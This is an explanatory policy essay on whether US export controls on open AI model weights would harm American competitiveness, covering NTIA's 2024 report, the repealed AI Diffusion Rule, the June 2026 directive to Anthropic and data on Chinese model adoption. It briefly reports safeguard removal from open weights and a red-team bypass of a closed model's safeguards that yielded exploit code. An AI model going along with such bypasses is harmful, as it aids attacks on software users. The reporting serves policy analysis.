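# The competitiveness objection to export controls on open AI model weights

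## What an export control on open weights would be, and what US law has done so far

An export control on open AI model weights is a proposed rule that would require American developers to get a government licence before people in other countries could download certain models. No such rule is in force. Its supporters want to stop China, and anyone who would misuse the models, from building on American work. The main argument against it, the competitiveness objection, is that it would cripple American open development while Chinese companies kept releasing their own models, so the United States would lose influence and gain little security.

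### Weights, and what changes when a developer publishes them

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine what it produces from a given input. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets others send requests through a website or, from their own software, through an API. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Some arrangements fall in between, such as access for vetted researchers only, or a staged release that widens over months.

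*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), gives the fullest official account of what changes when weights are published. Users can retrain the model on new data, compress it or merge it with others, all with far less skill and computing power than training a model from scratch would take. They can also remove the safeguards and share the altered copy. The developer cannot recall the weights or see what people do with them. The French company Mistral AI, for example, released Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Because users run the model on their own machines, a hospital can keep patient data in-house, but a criminal can also use the model unobserved.

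Users get round the safeguards on closed models too, with cleverly worded prompts or by fine-tuning the models through the API. NTIA judged that open models have significantly fewer safeguards overall, which is a difference of degree.

Marginal risk is the risk an open release adds beyond what closed models and existing technology already make possible. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* points out that people make AI-generated sexual images of children, and of adults who never consented, with open models well under 10 billion parameters (roughly, the number of weights). Those models were too small to count as "dual-use foundation models" under the federal definition of the time. The harm is grave, but a new and much larger open model probably adds little to it, since offenders already have the smaller models. A licence rule for large models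 would leave those smaller models available.

### How export law works, and why publication escapes it

The Bureau of Industry and Security, also part of the Commerce Department, runs the Export Administration Regulations, which list sensitive items by classification number and specify which destinations require a licence for each. COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations* (2001), a handout for research universities, defines "export" to include releasing technology or software to a foreign national as well as shipping it out of the country. Lawyers call a release to a foreign national a deemed export. Showing a controlled file to a foreign engineer in California can therefore require a licence, just as emailing it abroad can. The Commerce Department relied on this broad meaning in June 2026, when it required a licence for any foreign person's access to two closed Anthropic models.

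eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, as in force in August 2026, excludes unclassified technology and software from the export regulations if they have been made available to the public without restrictions on passing them on. Posting them on a public website is enough, as is placing them in an open library or handing them out at an open conference. The exclusion also covers manuscripts, datasets and algorithms that an author submits with the intention of publishing. An open-weight release fits the definition of "published" almost perfectly, so a developer who posts weights for anyone to download needs no export licence, whatever the model can do.

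To control open weights, the Bureau would have to list them as an item and prevent the exclusion for published material from exempting them. This would not be hard to draft, because the regulations already deny the exclusion to two kinds of published file: certain encryption software, and files ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool to make a firearm. The firearm provision is the closer model for weights because it covers files that do something when a machine runs them, and it applies specifically to internet posting. Another paragraph could cover weights above a capability threshold.

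A public download page serves anonymous visitors, some of them foreign, so a developer who needed a licence to export open weights would in practice need one to publish them at all. According to an essay in Just Security, developers would have to run know-your-customer checks, the identity checks that banks make, "destroying the core of open access". Restricting downloads to verified Americans would not work for long, because any recipient could repost the file. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of the weights at publication. A control therefore has to apply before publication, which means it affects American users as well as foreign ones.

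### Two other policies that go by similar names

Much of the argument in the summer of 2026 was about whether Americans should be allowed to use Chinese models, rather than about controls on American weights. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) covered talk in July of banning the use of Chinese models in the United States. According to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, administration officials had suggested "export controls and other restrictions" on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. The phrase can confuse readers because such restrictions would first affect American businesses that build on Chinese models, whereas a control on American weights would affect American developers.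 Chinese laboratories could go on publishing under either.

Chip controls are a separate policy. They limit the hardware that foreign companies can use to train and run models, and in November 2026 the Bureau extended them to computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries. One can favour chip controls and oppose any control on weights, which is roughly the position of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. SiliconANGLE reported that he wants limits on chip exports, action against industrial-scale distillation, and safety tests for sufficiently powerful models, whether open or closed, and that he calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

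### The NTIA report of July 2024

The official history starts with President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which directed the Commerce Department to consult the public on models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for comments in February 2024, received 332, and published its report in July.

NTIA considered export controls on open weights, along with outright bans on wide distribution, mandatory staged release, and government approval of the licence terms that developers attach to their models. It said restrictions could make it harder to misuse models trained on biological data, and could keep "countries of concern" from gaining a research advantage by building on American models. But it said they could also slow research, including safety research, and drive investment and talent to more permissive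 countries. NTIA also noted that if other capable countries did not restrict their own weights, the risks would persist whatever the United States did. Much of the later competitiveness objection already appears in these arguments, though NTIA added that targeted restrictions might do less harm than broad ones.

NTIA concluded that the evidence neither showed that restrictions were warranted nor ruled out that they would be needed later. It advised the government to leave open weights unrestricted for the time being, collect and evaluate evidence, and keep restrictions available in case the risks grew. Among other things, it wanted the government to track how long after a capability appeared in leading closed models it appeared in open ones. NTIA regarded closed models as a leading indicator, so auditing the best of them would show what open models would soon be able to do.

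NTIA admitted a weakness in its plan to watch and wait: without better research and monitoring, evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might emerge only after developers had built or released the models. Late evidence is a nuisance with a closed model, but it may come too late for an open one because nobody can recall the weights. The policy is therefore sound only if closed models are in fact ahead of open ones and someone is testing the closed models.

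### The AI Diffusion Rule, 2025–2026

Six months later, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security put weights on the control list for the first time. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, took effect on January 13, 2025, with compliance due from May 15. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also created a new classification, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Bureau reasoned that such models could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction and support powerful cyberattacks.

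The control at first covered models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could still send these models' weights to most of the world under a licence exception. According to Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* (2025), when an exporter did need a licence, the Bureau of Industry and Security would generally start from a presumption of denial. Under the Bureau's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), weights produced abroad with advanced chips subject to US export law could also become subject to that law, as could fine-tuned versions.

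The new classification did not cover open weights, which counted as published under the existing exclusion. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the Bureau's reason that the economic and social benefits of unlicensed publication "currently outweigh the risks". The security conditions for data centres contained the same exemption. Operators had to keep controlled weights on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave through any interface, to prevent theft, but these conditions did not apply to developers who chose to publish their weights.

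A further clause exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, on the marginal-risk reasoning that there is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download a better one. Each time a laboratory anywhere published a stronger open model, the closed models it overtook would drop out of the control. *The Open Weight Paradox* concludes that the exemptions left the rule "largely symbolic". That is fair as a comment on open weights, but less fair to the rule itself, which was meant to prevent theft and transfer of the strongest closed models. The exemptions left those models under control for as long as they stayed ahead of the best open one.

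On May 13, 2025, two days before compliance was due, the Bureau of Industry and Security under President Trump began to rescind the Diffusion Rule and told its enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The Bureau published the formal repeal in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on November 19, 2026, and confirmed there that nobody had ever enforced the rule. There is therefore no record of how a control on weights affects developers or foreign users, and both sides of the dispute argue from forecasts and analogies.

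### The testing framework of August 2026

The Trump administration took a different route with new models. After an executive order of June 2, 2026, it set up a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government early access to their most advanced models for testing. The White House went through the framework with technology companies on August 4. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework would not apply to open-weight models, citing three anonymous people familiar with the policy. The White House had not published the text, so the evidence for the exemption comes from press reports. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) likewise describes it as an exemption for open models made by US companies.

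*白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua that draws on the American press, states that only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability were to go to the government for review. An exempt open model might still face review later if its capabilities increased sharply. Such a review would be of little use unless it came before the stronger version was released.

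When the scheme took shape, open models were still behind the best closed ones, so exempting them posed little immediate security risk. Tech Policy Press nonetheless argues that the exemption is a mistake. It agrees that banning open models would be "a terrible idea", but says their ordinary use carries foreseeable risks, which companies should have to reduce whether they release a model openly or not. Under its approach, the government could test open models before release and require fixes without any export control.

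### Are weights speech?

Requiring developers to obtain a licence before publishing raises a free-speech question under the First Amendment. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, meaning a government veto before publication. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export licensing of encryption source code on this ground. A federal appeals panel sided with him in 1999, but the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. One commenter told NTIA that AI companies might use the same reasoning against export restrictions on weights.

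Whether the reasoning extends to weights depends on what weights are. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, whereas weights serve mainly as instructions for a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* goes further, arguing that a limit on transmitting weights targets the dangerous things they enable, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such limits even for source code. Another Lawfare essay disagrees, arguing that language models are models of expressive activity and have a clear claim to count as "pure speech". If so, a restriction would face strict scrutiny, and the government would have to show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule.

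Rozenshtein's distinction seems the stronger argument about the files themselves, since nobody reads billions of numbers for their message. It gives less support to a rule that also covered research papers explaining how to build a model. Those papers are plainly speech, and to block one the government would have to show that publishing it posed an imminent threat to national security.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) treats whether weights are speech as unsettled and recommends that any licensing regime carry First Amendment protections regardless. Those protections, for a licensing scheme that affects speech, would include clear standards for approval and refusal, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a requirement that the government justify each denial. The Diffusion Rule's presumption of denial put the burden on the applicant instead. Congress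 or the Bureau could not expect the same presumption in a control on open weights to survive in a court that regarded weights as speech.

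## The objection stated, and the burden on American developers

The competitiveness objection comes down to four premises:

1. An American control on open weights would fall hardest on American companies that publish their models.
2. Chinese companies can build and publish open models of comparable ability.
3. Users who could no longer get American open models would adopt Chinese ones.
4. The United States would therefore lose influence and talent, while the risk that prompted the control remained.

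Premise 4 is a conclusion whose parts need different support. The risk remains if someone who intends misuse can download a Chinese model that is capable enough, whether or not anybody else adopts it. The United States loses influence only if foreign businesses, universities and governments switch. Researchers may leave simply because they want to work where they can publish. So a person could doubt that the world would move to Chinese models and still think that a control would not improve security.

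### Who makes the objection, and in what form

In comments to NTIA, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT 2024), a civil-liberties group, applied the argument directly to exports. It looked at models with more than 35 billion parameters on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Several were Chinese, others came from France and the United Arab Emirates, and the only American one was Meta's Llama 2. CDT doubted that limiting foreign access to American models would do much except slow open development and give foreign developers a better chance to dominate it. It had selected the models by size rather than quality, and it acknowledged that it had no access to classified information.

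Other comments to NTIA addressed restrictions in general. In *R Street Submits Regulatory Comments*, written for the think tank R Street, Thierer (2024) warns of "global innovation arbitrage", in which developers and investors move to whichever country treats them best. The main example is Falcon 180B, which a state-backed institute in Abu Dhabi released less than two months after Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023. Falcon 180B was about two and a half times the size of Llama 2, which had 70 billion parameters. A bigger model isn't always better, but the release does show that developers in countries other than China might also fill a gap.

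Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024), in *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute*, argue that stifling open models could give an economic advantage to countries that let them flourish. They add that China, Iran and North Korea can train their own models, and that the Chinese government is wary of American ones because it fears hidden security exploits. If so, withholding American weights would deny Beijing little. Wilson and Hine (2025), in *U.S. Open-Source AI Governance*, a report from the Center for AI Policy, found that Chinese open-source developers nonetheless depended on Meta's Llama models, which the developers blamed on a shortage of computing power. Both accounts could be true, since the Chinese government and Chinese developers have different worries, but if the second is right, export controls could deny those developers something they rely on.

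NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, a chapter of its 2024 report, gives the fullest official statement of the argument about influence. Foreign governments that can use American open models may not bother to build their own AI industry, which would need data centres, software, trained people and years of funding. NTIA expected wide use of those models to help the United States set norms for AI abroad. *Policy Approaches*, the chapter that weighs restrictions and advises against them, lists as one drawback that the United States and its allies would have less say over who received particular weights if restrictions drove developers abroad.

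In *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, published in Just Security, Schiffer (2026) argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never have the money to train a leading model, and that many can't afford to depend entirely on expensive closed ones. They will build on open models and adapt them to local languages and laws. Schiffer concludes that shutting down American open-weight development "would redirect the global spread of open AI toward Chinese models". This assumes a shutdown, the most drastic form a control could take. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues more broadly that policymakers should abandon export controls that miss their aims at serious cost. An essay in Tech Policy Press predicts that sweeping controls might instead lead allies and neutral countries to develop their own alternatives. In that case the United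 States would lose users without China gaining them.

The best-known industry statement is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated July 24. More than 200 organisations signed it, including Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas".

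The letter states only part of the objection, though people often cite it as if it stated the whole. It mentions neither China nor export controls. According to Tech Policy Press, the industry campaign was a response to talk of restrictions on Chinese open models, so the signatories weren't answering a proposal to license American weights. The letter is decent evidence that a large part of the industry expects restrictions to push work abroad, and its signatories include companies whose main AI products are closed. Many of the others sell chips or computing power to people who run open models, or build products on those models, and would lose business if open models became unavailable.

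Not all opponents of export controls accept the objection. An essay in Lawfare, written after the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026, calls it a fallacy that denying rivals access keeps the United States ahead. It just as firmly rejects the competitiveness objection in its most general form, the belief that the country cannot risk regulating AI at home because China will not.

### Why a licence rule weighs more on open developers

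A rule can heavily burden open developers without mentioning them. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Considerations for governing open foundation models* (Science, 2024) that most policy proposals don't mention open models, but some may still do disproportionate damage to innovation around open models.

*Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), an earlier Stanford brief, explains how this happens with legal liability and watermarking. If the law made developers liable for whatever their models generate, an open developer would be liable for the output of copies that strangers had altered. If it required developers to mark AI-generated text, users could lose or remove the mark by retraining the model. A closed developer has much more control over how people use its model, and some already promise to cover copyright claims against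 their customers. The brief also names licensing as a policy likely to harm open developers disproportionately, but it does not discuss export controls.

Its reasoning carries over to them fairly easily, because an export licence depends on knowing who the user is. Suppose two American firms finish equally capable models in the same week. One sells access through a hosted service and the other publishes its weights. A new rule requires a licence before users in China and a few other countries can access either model, whether hosted or downloaded. Say 1,000 organisations want each model, 50 of them in the restricted countries.

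The closed firm asks its customers for identity documents, turns away the 50 or applies for licences for some of them, and serves the other 950. If it later learns that a customer lied, it closes the account. The open firm can't serve the 950 without also making the file available to the 50, because anyone who downloads it can pass it on. It would need a licence to publish to the whole world, including China. A government that made the rule to keep weights from China would presumably refuse, so the open firm would lose all its users, compared with 5 percent for the closed firm.

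The open firm could instead run the model as a hosted service and keep the 950 as customers, publish a weaker model that the rule doesn't cover, or move the work abroad. Hosting might keep the firm in business, but it would not help a hospital that wanted to keep patient data on its own machines or a researcher who needed to study the weights. The rule would in effect ban American open developers from publishing covered models, though they could still do business.

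Premise 1 is therefore right about the mechanism. That alone doesn't make a control a bad idea, because the open firm pays more for the same reason that supporters of controls worry about it: it cannot choose or monitor its users. NTIA quotes OpenAI on this. Working with Microsoft, OpenAI had cut off several state-backed hacking groups that were misusing GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. It said it could not have done so if the weights had been public. (NTIA drew a second lesson from the episode, that adversaries may use closed models even when open ones are available.)

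Bommasani and colleagues object to rules that place a heavier burden on open developers "without meaningfully reducing risk", and their objection depends on that condition. If withholding an American model kept a dangerous capability from people who could not get it elsewhere, even a very uneven burden might be worth imposing.

### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

The closed firm in the example screens its customers easily, but a real one could not do so immediately. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two closed models: Fable 5, for general use, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a few trusted security partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national. The order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).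 It applied inside and outside the United States and, as Fortune (2026) also reported, to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind.

The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. A group of American organisations won approval to use Mythos 5 again on June 26. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and general access to Fable 5 returned on July 1, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

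A report by Amazon researchers had prompted the order. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones, including the Chinese open model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the matter down, and the comparison covers one technique, not everything the models can do. Anthropic itself said that Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model.

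The case is useful but limited evidence for premise 1. A company with user accounts, billing and monitoring could not sort people by nationality at a few hours' notice, and a developer with a public download page would have even less to go on. Given some months, however, a hosted service could collect documents as banks do, or admit only customers it had checked. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which a closed developer can do. An ordinary licence rule would probably burden closed developers less than the June shutdown did, so open developers would fare worse by comparison than the case suggests.

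Anthropic also had a remedy that no open developer has. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. If Fable 5 had been an open model, people would already have been downloading it for three days when the order arrived, and Anthropic could not have added the classifier to their copies.

*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an essay in Foreign Policy In Focus, treats the reversal as a sign that such controls are hard to sustain while comparable models are available elsewhere. That may be so, but the government lifted the order after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards, which would explain the reversal just as well. Both models were closed and the interruption lasted less than three weeks, so the case does not test whether foreign users would abandon American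 open models for Chinese ones.

### Would a narrow control spare most developers?

Supporters of controls can reply that the rules need not require a license for every open model. A rule covering only the few most capable models would leave university laboratories, hobbyists and most start-ups alone. NTIA conceded that targeted restrictions might be less burdensome than broad ones, and much of the case against controls is directed at broad ones.

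Wilson and Hine judged that "blanket export controls on all open-source AI models" would probably be counterproductive. Checking the identity of every user of every open model would badly disrupt work on specialised applications but have little effect on the most advanced capabilities. It would do little to stop Chinese misuse and nothing to stop misuse by Americans, and it would make American technology more awkward for other countries to use. Most of the disruption comes from covering every model, which a narrow rule would not do. Thierer quotes an open-source developer's fear that people working "from dorm rooms and dining tables" could not comply with licensing. Hardly any of these developers train leading models, so a narrow rule would mostly avoid that problem too.

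The reply is right that a narrow rule would apply to few developers. It is a weaker answer to the concern about American competitiveness, because the few models covered would be the strongest American open models, which are the most likely to win foreign users from Chinese rivals. The rule could also affect developers who build on such models but never train one. A start-up that adapts other people's weights would have to use the best American model below the threshold, pay for a hosted model, or download a foreign one.

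It is also hard to define which models the controls should cover. Trivedi and Meysenburg point out that a threshold based on computing power misses improved models that need less computing power, and tempts malicious developers to stay just below the threshold. NTIA had a similar worry about rules tied to specific benchmarks. A broader test of dangerous capabilities would identify risky models more accurately, but a company would learn the result only after paying for the training. An open developer who fears a refusal at that stage has a reason to drop the project or take it abroad, even if the government would have approved the release.

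Wilson and Hine would instead require developers to assess the risks of each model before opening it, with independent checks on the assessments. A developer might release most models without conditions but ask academics for an institutional email address before giving them full access to one built for chemistry and biology. This approach would address misuse by Americans as well as foreigners, and would probably be much less disruptive. But it appears to let the developer decide whether to release a model, so it would not satisfy someone who thinks a few models are too dangerous to publish at all.

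The burden of a narrow control would depend mostly on what else foreign users could download. If the best Chinese open model were well behind the controlled American models, they would give up a lot by switching to it, and many might pay for a hosted American model instead. If it were about as good, the best open models still available to them would be Chinese.

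## Whether Chinese open models take the place of American ones

In mid-2024, a foreign company that lost access to American open models would have had trouble finding anything as good. NTIA judged at the time that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries, including China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had told NTIA that leading Chinese labs were reaching similar performance by reusing the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama.

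*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and found that the best Chinese model overtook the best American one in December 2024 because of DeepSeek V3. The report relied partly on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one.

### How good the Chinese models are

By April 2026 the three best open models were all Chinese, according to *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines scores on reasoning, coding and knowledge, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro each scored 54, while the best closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 60. In July, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which scored 57 and ranked third among all models, behind two closed American ones, according to Taboga's *The Reaction of Financial Markets*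 (2026).

Running the whole index on K3 cost $2,437, 29 percent less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but more than three times as much as on GLM-5.2, a slightly weaker open model from the Chinese company Zhipu. K3 was also about half as fast as the leading American models. Still, a foreign business that wants an open model can choose between a Chinese one close to the best available and a much cheaper Chinese one that scores a few points lower.

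The best American open model came tenth, behind six Chinese models, in the latest independent ranking that two House committees consulted for a November 2026 report, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

Open models as a group still trail the best closed ones. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, puts the average lag since January at four months, slightly longer than in October 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, gives a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests whose questions are private. The longer lag probably deserves more weight, since developers can't train a model on questions they haven't seen.

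The gap has been wide in hacking. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that K3 scored 32.2 percent overall when British and American government institutes tested it in July, against an average of 76.2 percent for top American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. But in September, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee took this as a sign that the American lead in cybersecurity was no longer safe.

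The comparison with closed models matters less for premise 2 than it seems to, because a control on open weights would withhold American open models. The best of those rank below several Chinese ones, so most foreign users would lose little by switching. The gap between Chinese open models and American closed ones would matter if an American laboratory published a model as strong as its best closed one. On these estimates, no Chinese open model would match it for about four to ten months, and a control could keep it from foreign users for about that long. The objection is therefore much stronger against a control on the kind of model American laboratories publish now than against one that applies only to a big jump in capability.

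Premise 2 also assumes that Chinese companies will keep publishing their models' weights. Moonshot posted those of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) places the model 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models on the Intelligence Index. Its score of 46 to 47 is lower than K3's was in July, probably because Artificial Analysis has made the index harder, so the two gaps are not good evidence of a trend. EconoTimes also reports that American limits on computing power could delay the next models from Zhipu and Moonshot. The House committees add that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Users could keep the weights they already had, but they might wait a long time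 for better ones.

### What the adoption figures measure

People don't necessarily adopt a good substitute when one is available. Most of the evidence on adoption comes from downloads. The House committees state that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads on the leading repository over the preceding year. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the repository, gives the same figure in a March post. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* dates it to the year ending in February 2026 and gives the American share as 36.5 percent.

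In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) published the underlying download history and a stricter count with very different results. They used Hugging Face's internal logs to count each user at most once a day, and they excluded downloads of models more than a year old because automated software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses. For models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1 percent of downloads and American developers 15.8 percent. More than half of the downloads were of models from unaffiliated individuals and international online groups, many of which repackage other people's models.

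National shares are larger when researchers credit a repackaged model to the company that first trained it, or leave out some kinds of model, such as image models. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) used the public dashboard for the same dataset and got a Chinese share of over 45 percent. Lambert and Brand counted only prominent language models and found that Chinese ones had been downloaded 1.15 billion times by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American ones. China leads in every count that gives figures for both countries, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the method.

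None of these figures measures deployment. A company that copies a model to its own servers and uses it for a year may count as one download, while an automated test may download the same file every day. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters also account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. In February 2026, six small models from Alibaba's Qwen family had as many downloads as six rival developers combined, including OpenAI and NVIDIA. Most of the download data therefore concerns models that a narrow control on the most capable ones would not cover.

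American developers look better among large models. Lambert and Brand compared each model's downloads with a target for its size class. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super reached 17 to 20 times their targets, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell well short of its own.

OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, comes closer to measuring use because it records how much text each model processes. Chinese models' share of the text processed by open models there rose from 2.8 percent to 72.7 percent in the 14 months to January 2026. But the data covers only the ten most used open models each month, and Longpre and colleagues thought OpenRouter's customers were too unusual to represent the whole market. The data also excludes closed models, so when someone switches from Llama to ChatGPT, the Chinese share rises even if use of Chinese models does not.

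*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) avoids that problem by studying scientific papers, in which researchers name the models they used, open or closed. Dunivin searched 21 million articles for model names, then used trained classifiers to remove false matches (such as "llama" meaning the animal), passing mentions, and statements that AI had helped with the writing. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. Papers that use a single model family are the most informative, since researchers who compare many models tend to include all the well-known ones.

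In the first half of 2026, 44 percent of single-family papers used an open-weight family, and 61 percent of those used a Chinese one, mostly Qwen. Chinese open models therefore appeared in about 27 percent of all single-family papers, compared with 44 percent for OpenAI's GPT family.

Much of that use was inside China. After adjusting for date and research field, Dunivin estimates that 37.1 percent of papers with a lead or final author at a Chinese institution used a Chinese open model. Among papers with no visible link to China, 9.2 percent used a Chinese open model, 18.5 percent used an open model from elsewhere, and the rest used closed models. The Chinese share of this group was only 0.3 percent in 2023, so use of Chinese models is growing abroad, but in 2026 scientists outside China who used an open model still usually chose a non-Chinese one. These estimates are rough, since Dunivin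 could identify the institutions behind only about 40 percent of the 2026 papers that used Qwen. Published papers also reflect choices that researchers made months earlier.

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found instead that American and Chinese researchers engage with Chinese models at similar rates. Jin and colleagues seem to have counted references to models, which would explain much of the difference from Dunivin's findings. Dunivin separates use from mention, so that study is the better guide to who would switch. Jin and colleagues also found that American patents almost never mention Chinese models, though companies may have legal or political reasons for leaving them out.

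| Measure | Period | Chinese share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Downloads of new models, all types (Longpre and colleagues) | Aug 2024–Aug 2025 | 17.1% |
| Downloads in the platform's own summary (Hugging Face) | Feb 2025–Feb 2026 | 41% |
| Cumulative downloads of prominent language models (Lambert and Brand) | Nov 2023–Mar 2026 | 56% |
| Text processed by open models on OpenRouter (Lambert and Brand) | Jan 2026 | 72.7% |
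| Open-weight choices in single-family papers (Dunivin) | Jan–Jun 2026 | 61% |
| All single-family papers with no visible link to China (Dunivin) | 2026, adjusted | 9.2% |

### Why American companies use Chinese models

The two House committees, Homeland Security and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, spent seven months looking at how American companies use Chinese models. Their Republican chairmen published the results on November 20, 2026. The committees obtained internal documents from the three companies they studied, so the report includes details that download counts don't show.

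Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has used 25 Chinese model families, each costing at least $5,000 in computing and operation. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the base model.

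The committees concluded that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. They found that no American developer offered a comparable open model at the same price. In announcing the *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the House Select Committee on China described a choice between "expensive or proprietary U.S. models and cheap, capable China-based alternatives". Three companies are too few to establish how common the practice is, but they show that large American businesses will build important services on Chinese models even when they are free to use American ones. Foreign businesses have less reason than American ones to avoid Chinese models.

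It is harder to say how much influence this gives China. Airbnb and DoorDash have no contracts with Chinese developers and have paid them nothing. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. The chairmen compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later paid billions to remove, but DoorDash's answer suggests that most of the models it uses would be much easier to replace. That would also make it easier for an American developer to win customers back with a better model, if the government allowed it to publish one.

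The committees recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk infrastructure. They also recommend a national effort to develop American open models, under the heading "Build the American Alternative". An export control on the strongest American open models would work against that effort.

According to IANS, a Chinese military tender in July required bidders to integrate DeepSeek into a cyber training facility, and a separate military project called for models from four Chinese developers. This affects what China would lose from export controls, because at least for those purposes its military already has domestic models it is willing to use.

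### What Chinese models owe to American ones

Supporters of controls can reply that Chinese models are good because their developers learn from American ones. The House committees found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. If American controls stopped this extraction, the Chinese substitutes might become much worse. But a control on open weights would stop only some of the ways Chinese developers learn from American models.

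An export control would keep Chinese developers from downloading new American weights and retraining them. This may have mattered a lot when many of them depended on Llama, but fewer people now build on it. Lambert and Brand found that Meta's share of new derivatives, or models made by adapting an existing one, fell from 44 percent in August 2024 to 11 percent in February 2026, when Qwen's share was 69 percent. American companies also borrow from Chinese ones, as Anysphere did when it used Moonshot's model.

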